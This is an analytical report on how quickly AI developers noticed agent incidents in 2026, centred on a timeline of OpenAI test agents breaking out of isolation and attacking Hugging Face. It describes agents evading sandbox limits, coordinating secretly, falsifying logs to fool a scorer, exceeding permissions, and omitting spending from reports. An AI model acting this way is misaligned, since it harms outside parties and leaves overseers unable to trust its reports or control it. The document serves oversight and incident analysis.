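Developers have less reason to look for such improvements in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score may delay a release. Safety testers therefore need the time and access to look for them independently. METR tries out harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks before running the main test, which reduces the risk of tuning the harness to that test.

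Outside evaluators can also learn about models that the public hasn't seen. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models in its data.

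The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for interpreting the trend. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The results from the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

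But outsiders' access is limited. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. An evaluator may therefore recognise an ability months before it can tell the hospital.

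## Studies of AI agents at work

A test shows what a model can do under the tester's conditions. An agent's influence also depends on what real work people let it do and whether anyone checks that work. Some of the most capable agents are used inside the companies that built them, where outsiders can rarely observe them.

### Inside four AI companies

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the confidential facts that METR could use in the public report. METR assessed companies rather than individual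 models, so it could repeat the assessment at intervals without waiting for a product launch.

METR studied whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer at the hospital's vendor might ask an agent to speed up the booking software, and the agent might start ten copies of itself on spare company servers and leave them running after the job is done. To judge how likely a rogue deployment was, METR looked at means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

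METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent, the skills an agent would need to stay hidden from a security team.

The evidence suggests that agents misbehave more to cheat at tasks than to gain power. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. But a small rogue deployment doesn't require a desire for power, since an agent might start extra copies of itself just to finish its work.

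The best models had to reason in ordinary written language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their reasoning. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The detection lag *D* might therefore have been long if nobody was looking, but the company could still have stopped the agents once it looked.

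METR expected this to become less true within months. It published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's data, that length grew by about 40% in those nine weeks.

The companies had some control over what METR could publish. They could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. They could also redact or anonymise material, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It admits that its need for good working relationships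 affected these decisions. The published details therefore probably make the companies look better than the full evidence would. However, no company had the right to approve the report itself, and METR stands by its conclusions.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. It has instead published narrower reviews of Anthropic, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

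### The 44 incidents

The version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from about June 2026 lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its permitted scope and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

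| Where METR got the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (safety documents that accompany its models) | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half the list came from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour. METR also picked the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. The total of 44 therefore can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst.

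The list would also miss an agent that successfully erased its traces, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch. A smaller weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 produced the finer scores within METR's four severity levels, and seven of the incidents come from that model's system card.

### How users' approval habits change

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy looked at more ordinary use. It covered millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and through the interface that other firms use to build products on its models, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

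Claude Code users can approve each action or let the agent run without asking. In one study, new users gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The figure was above 40% for people with 750 or more sessions, according to reading notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

These two changes fit together because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but once they stop approving actions, they have to notice mistakes and step in. That may be a sensible way to work for a programmer who can undo an edit. It is a poor way to supervise the hospital's assistant when it messages patients, because a clerk can't recall a message after it has been sent.

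Growing trust isn't the only possible cause. Anthropic notes, in a text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged roughly five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether their habits changed or heavy users were different to begin with. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show how one person's habits change.

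The study also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. jc-aiwiki notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. This would be expected if people were giving existing models more freedom, as the hypothetical hospital did between January and June. Product improvements and more ambitious tasks could also explain it.

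Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy that people give them. The Decoder reports that the company cites as evidence METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But that figure measures how long tasks take a human, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent may finish a five-hour human task in much less time, so the two numbers don't show how large the gap is. If the gap is large, agents' influence could grow quickly without a new model, because users only need to change a setting.

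Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* were less optimistic about supervision. The paper argues that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. The higher interruption rate is some evidence against this, at least for programmers who use the tool every day, but it is weak evidence about a hospital clerk who can't easily tell a good bed allocation from a bad one.

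### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

Anthropic also tracks delegation in its own research, using a measure it calls the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

A small, constant bias toward crediting Claude couldn't explain the rise. If the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work people led, February's figure would have been about 5% or more. But the bias could have grown if Anthropic changed the rating model or if Claude wrote more of the records the model read. People could check this by rating a random sample of the work themselves. With 400 items and a true share of 26%, their estimate would fall between about 22% and 30% in 95% of samples.

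Staff estimates are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the individual gains were real, Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had only about doubled in speed.

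METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of that speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also cautions that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

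The company and its reviewer also disagreed about a warning threshold. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed their early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, so the public learned of the possible crossing nearly four months after 15 July. METR had exceptional access, and most companies' outside reviewers would probably take longer.

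### What outsiders can count

People without access to a company have to rely on what developers and users make public. The AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of agents on the market, draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. It can show what a developer discloses about a product, but not how people use the product or how often it goes wrong.

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which users share conversations with an AI that misbehaved. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The researchers count scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the developer or user wants, and related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

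The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated the strength of the evidence in each one from 0 to 9. 895 posts scored at least 5, and after merging duplicates the researchers counted 698 separate incidents.

One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer who maintains a popular software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, but one agent deleted infrastructure that held two and a half years of students' work.

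The scoring is careful, but the number of false alarms is hard to know. On a trial set of 52 posts, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect). That set is too small to detect a very low error rate, yet if Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for about 370 of the 895 reports. About three-quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score of 5, which the researchers use for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility.

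Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the trend. The researchers acknowledge that heavier use of agents and better evidence in users' posts could be part of the explanation. For example, if the number of agent sessions doubled and users became 1.7 times as likely to report each incident, the count would rise 3.4-fold even if the rate of misbehaviour per session stayed the same. That rate would then need to rise only about 1.4-fold to produce the full increase. Nobody outside the AI companies has the session counts needed to do this calculation properly.

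Later figures show that a monthly count can easily mislead. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July and calls the pace a record, but the researchers had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless July's total was well above 300 or the method had changed, the near doubling was mostly due to a low count in June.

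The Observatory's count also depends on who posts. Software developers reported most of the at least 1,600 cases it logged in 2026, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*. A programmer whose files vanish is likely to notice and may well tell other programmers on X. A hospital clerk may not know that the assistant changed a rota, and might break patient confidentiality by posting a screenshot. The count will therefore tend to miss trouble in critical infrastructure, and it will miss any deception that users don't notice.

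Databases that rely on news reports favour dramatic stories and can take weeks or months to add a case. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. It records a news story about the Observatory's July count as a single incident, although the count covered more than 300 cases.

### Near misses and missing rates

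Observation can reveal a dangerous action before it does harm. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts. Such behaviour would give the hospital good reason to restrict an assistant's access to email, whatever the cause.

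The cause is much harder to establish. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions, but wasn't sure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. The scripts show what the agent was prepared to write, but not whether it would have run them in other circumstances.

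The rate of serious incidents would be easier to measure than intent. A developer could draw sessions at random, have people review them, and publish the number of serious incidents and the number of sessions reviewed. If reviewers found none in 10,000 sessions, the true rate would be below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. A company that handles a million sessions a day could still have up to about 300 serious incidents daily, plus any that the reviewers failed to recognise.

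## Incidents in 2026 and how long they took to notice

AI companies recognised several of their 2026 incidents weeks or months late. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes enough dates to reconstruct what its staff had seen by the time of the break-in.

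### The signs before the break-in

The trouble started in training, with tasks that agents couldn't complete as intended. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to connect through a shared server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

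| Date | Who saw a sign | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team, which saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | Security responders, after an automatic alert | Activity from an ExploitGym test, whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
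| 4–5 July | Incident responders, after heavy agent activity made the server fail | An intruder had gained administrator-level control of the server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI staff, after Hugging Face announced an intrusion | An attack that might have exposed OpenAI's data | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it had |
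| 19–20 July | Security responders, after another automatic alert | At first, unexpected behaviour in a test; a day later, the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about 54 days after the team's sighting, which OpenAI dates to around 26 May. The break-in had begun 8 days before that detection and 14 days after the June alert.

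The detection lag *D*, as defined in this report, was slightly longer than eight days. On 19 July OpenAI's responders had no reason to connect their alert with Hugging Face, so they recognised the break-in only on 20 July, after nine days. Hugging Face had recognised it within five days. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

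A prompt alert didn't give the responders enough time either. The alert on 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, the agents had started reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and the responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the terms of the first section, *D* + *R* was greater than *H*, although each was a matter of hours.

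The repair made on 5 and 6 July held for hardly any longer. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again by a new route at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents still had the same reason to look for others. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Someone who knew in early July what the message board was for might have removed the impossible tasks before restarting the test.

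According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. But one team had seen the board in late May, and other responders had described it on 27 June. So one team can notice a problem immediately while the people able to stop the test take nearly two months to find out.

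### How clear was the warning?

Agents taking a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so a security team must expect alerts from such a test. The June alert may therefore not have been as obvious a warning at the time as it seems now. Judging the decision of 27 June requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI's report doesn't give that number.

Suppose OpenAI received 400 such alerts in a year, and stopping the test would have prevented a break-in after just one of them. If each stop loses a day of work, stopping at every alert is worthwhile only if a break-in does more harm than losing 400 days of work. With four alerts a year, the threshold is four days. The staff on call could therefore have been sensible to let the test continue if they received 400 alerts a year, but careless if they received four.

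Besides the alert, the responders had evidence from their investigation that agents in a test were using a server to communicate and to move through the network. Another team had already seen disallowed internet access. As an invented example, suppose that one test in 1,000 leads to an outside break-in, and that each of these two signs is ten times as common before a break-in as otherwise. Either sign alone would raise the chance of a break-in to about 1%, and both together would raise it to about 9% if the signs were independent. The real signs came partly from the same activity, so this calculation exaggerates their combined weight. Still, a 9% chance of a break-in would justify a pause that a 1% chance might not.

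The argument that the problem was clear only in hindsight is weakest for 5 July, because by then the responders knew that a test had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Serious harm had already happened. They treated it as a security fault and did much of the repair well, but they didn't find out why supposedly isolated agents had worked together to cause it, and the test restarted two days later.

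OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". "Should have" seems right for July, but the published evidence supports only "could have" for 27 June.

OpenAI already used software to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. In the same post, OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on.

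But the estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. A fairer test would be to run the monitors that existed in June on all of June's records and count both false alarms and catches.

### What the outside investigators could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the only independent account based on OpenAI's internal records of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

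About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 50 agents had found the board within hours of the first message, and less than three days later most of those still using it were taking part in the attack. Someone reviewing the logs weekly could have missed all of this until it was over.

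The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. They had worked out how to produce a correct-looking answer within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

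Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity dropped from 12 July because many agents, including all the coordinators that the investigators identified, had reached the end of their runs, and because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. It might have lasted longer if the runs had been longer or the agents had discovered something more useful.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, all on a small scale. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different records. If they describe the same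 ones, the conflict matters for detection, because a monitor that reads a falsified log will miss what the agent did.

The review is much less useful for judging OpenAI's staff. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the review, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

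That account omits an earlier episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. Fortune (2026) adds that the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and that one agent posted a workaround for the others. The agents stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down.

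OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't disclose the episode. The researchers' inference about the visits is circumstantial. If it is right, OpenAI had seen another warning sign, its agents coordinating on someone else's website, before the researchers published their findings on 4 September.

### How long other incidents took to notice

Anthropic's first incidents went unnoticed for longer. In its 30 July disclosure, Anthropic dates the earliest to April. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incident therefore went unnoticed for 84 to 113 days, depending on when in April it happened.

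Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Someone reading its reasoning would have seen a model that appeared to be doing the assigned exercise. The useful warning sign was traffic leaving a network that should have had none, which someone could have looked for without understanding the model.

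Spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber tests. If ten of them had reached a real organisation's systems, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 7% chance of including one. The review began two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the review, in which case OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its incidents sooner.

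The search then turned up more cases. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access on 10 September. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed four further kinds of unintended behaviour, some of them on US government agency websites. According to the White House, Anthropic had found these cases in late September (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic found them after widening its review from cyber tests that should have been offline to other tests, such as web searches, in which Claude was meant to use real websites.

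In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting related to an unsolved killing. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that the message was classed as spam and never reached the investigators, and that Anthropic told the police on 8 October. The spam filter kept the harm small, but the hypothetical hospital might have no such filter between its assistant and the patients it messages.

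OpenAI made several more disclosures. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that were asked to look up public data and broke into the live systems that held it. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. It left the spending out of its report, so anyone relying on the report would have had no reason to look further. OpenAI disclosed more in November, when the email scripts described in the previous section also became public.

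The case most relevant to a hospital involves the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident dates from 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. It is unknown when the developer noticed, so one can't tell how much of the delay was in detecting the problem and how much was in reporting it. The difference hardly matters to a clinic that uses the portal, because either way nobody told the government to check its records for nearly three months.

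| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When outsiders learned | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link recognised 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 to 9 days |
| OpenAI, German wiki | By June | Unknown | 4 September | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown (84 days until the government knew) |
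| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | 23 July | 30 July | 84 to 113 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic, web forms and restricted data | Unknown | Late September | 9 October | Unknown |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI, escape during training | 20 September | 20 September | By late September | Minutes, California alleges |
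| OpenAI, data portals and crypto wallet | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October | Unknown |
| OpenAI, disclosure of 18 November | Unknown | Unknown | 18 November | Unknown |
| Meta, access to real systems in testing | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI, its own test | July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (stopped within an hour of detection) |

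Only three rows have a usable detection lag, and those lags range from minutes to months. AISI's case gives the response time *R*, which was under an hour, but not how long the test had been going wrong before anyone noticed. Averaging these numbers would be a mistake.

The most recent measured lag is also the shortest. Companies are probably getting somewhat better at noticing incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that blocks an escape attempt before it runs and alerts a person. But recent incidents would look quick to notice even if nothing had improved, because any slow cases would not have been found yet. By early December, nobody could have recorded a lag of 100 days for an incident in late September, so any case that slow is still missing from the table.

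Many incidents may also be known only inside a company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of those cases public. The complaint's claims are unproven, and the 80 cases weren't all successful attacks. If the figures are right, about two-thirds of these cases were not public, so the table can't show what a typical incident looks like.

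### Capable agents or careless companies

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also sees it as a warning. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning we get. Commentators including Misra and Guerrero-Saade instead blame ordinary security negligence. If capability is the problem, the warning signs would be in what new models can do, but if negligence is the problem, they would be in how companies run their tests.

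The first reading explains why this happened in 2026, since a weaker model in the same badly guarded test would have done no harm. These agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. When OpenAI closed one route, they found another. OpenAI found that its models' attempts to probe their surroundings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The training had rewarded some of these attempts. On this evidence the behaviour could return in a better-guarded test, so the guards have to improve along with the models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

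But greater capability doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice, because the agents left tens of thousands of messages on the company's own server, overloaded it and described their plans in writing. The negligence reading explains the delay much better. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials, had not run its monitors on the test, and had restarted testing before it understood the July outage. Negligence also explains Anthropic's first incidents, which began with a connection that should have been closed. Kapoor and Narayanan hold a version of this view, since they think known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

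OpenAI's experiments after the incident partly support the negligence reading. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its ChatGPT customers get, their tendency to attack surrounding systems in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. That's a large effect for a change that takes so little effort. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a few might still have tried, and a few can be enough when agents share what they find.

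Each reading also serves someone's interests. A company that describes its failure as a warning about powerful AI draws attention to how powerful its product is. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's first statement was public relations first and an apology second. California needs to show fault to win its case. These motives don't make either reading wrong, and OpenAI admits weaknesses in its response in a later report.

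I think both capability and negligence are needed to explain the July break-in. The agents' ability made it possible, and poor security practice let it continue unnoticed for days. The two explanations differ more over what should happen next. If negligence was most of the problem, incidents should become rare once companies monitor their tests and isolate them properly, even as models improve. If capability matters more, serious incidents should continue even in well-run tests.

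The escape of 20 September is an early and ambiguous case. According to California, it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security, which supports the capability reading. The agent got out during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but didn't stop the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people stepped in. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. *D* had fallen from days to minutes, but if this alert was among the most severe, *R* was still about four times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed.

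## Why a visible warning may not bring timely action

Even an alert that comes within minutes has no effect until someone believes it and accepts the downsides of acting on it. That may take engineers hours and often takes governments years.

### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, they have built so much around the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). The hypothetical hospital could easily have limited its scheduling assistant in January, but it had no reason to. When a reason emerged by June, limiting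 the assistant was hard because no clerks still booked appointments by hand.

Collingridge thought people could manage this dilemma. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, he favoured acting early and adapting as new evidence came in. The hospital could do this by keeping its manual desk open.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in systems where one failure sets off others, the case for stepping in can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, a regulator that waits for a full picture of a flaw in a popular automated trading tool may find that stepping in no longer helps.

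Bengio and colleagues attribute their "evidence dilemma" to AI abilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Developers also have reasons to keep information to themselves. Collingridge's dilemma makes early action look easy, but Bengio and colleagues also warn of the downsides of an ineffective early rule.

*Both eyes open* (2023) examines over-regulation using a mathematical model in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. Measures that deter more unsafe behaviour also tend to slow companies down when the risk is low. In the model, over-regulation occurs when the risk is low enough and companies gain enough speed by neglecting safety. The level of risk and the speed gained are among the quantities governments know least about, so a government can't simply calculate the right moment to act.

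*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### What an 18-month response adds up to

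If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every *T* months, and a response takes *R* months, that length grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*R*/*T*)

| Response time | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

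Recent estimates for software work suggest that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. METR's older estimate, for the years since 2019, is seven months. Suppose a government starts writing a rule when agents can complete two-hour tasks. After 18 months, agents could complete 45-hour tasks at the faster rate, or 12-hour tasks at the slower one.

This calculation assumes a constant doubling time, and the growth during a slow response depends heavily on that figure. Over 18 months, time horizons would grow 12-fold if they doubled every five months and 64-fold if they doubled every three. The calculation also uses time horizons to measure what the government is worried about, but an agent that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous, and the horizons are measured mostly on tidy software tasks.

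The sum's most important assumption is that the government writes its rule for the systems it saw at the start. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, a date noted in a February briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues. A law that made developers test whatever they build, and hold back any model that fails, would stay useful longer than one that named particular abilities.

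### A monitor that is usually wrong

Companies can respond much faster than parliaments, but their staff have to decide which alerts deserve a response, and most alerts can be false even when the monitor seems good. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 112 is real.

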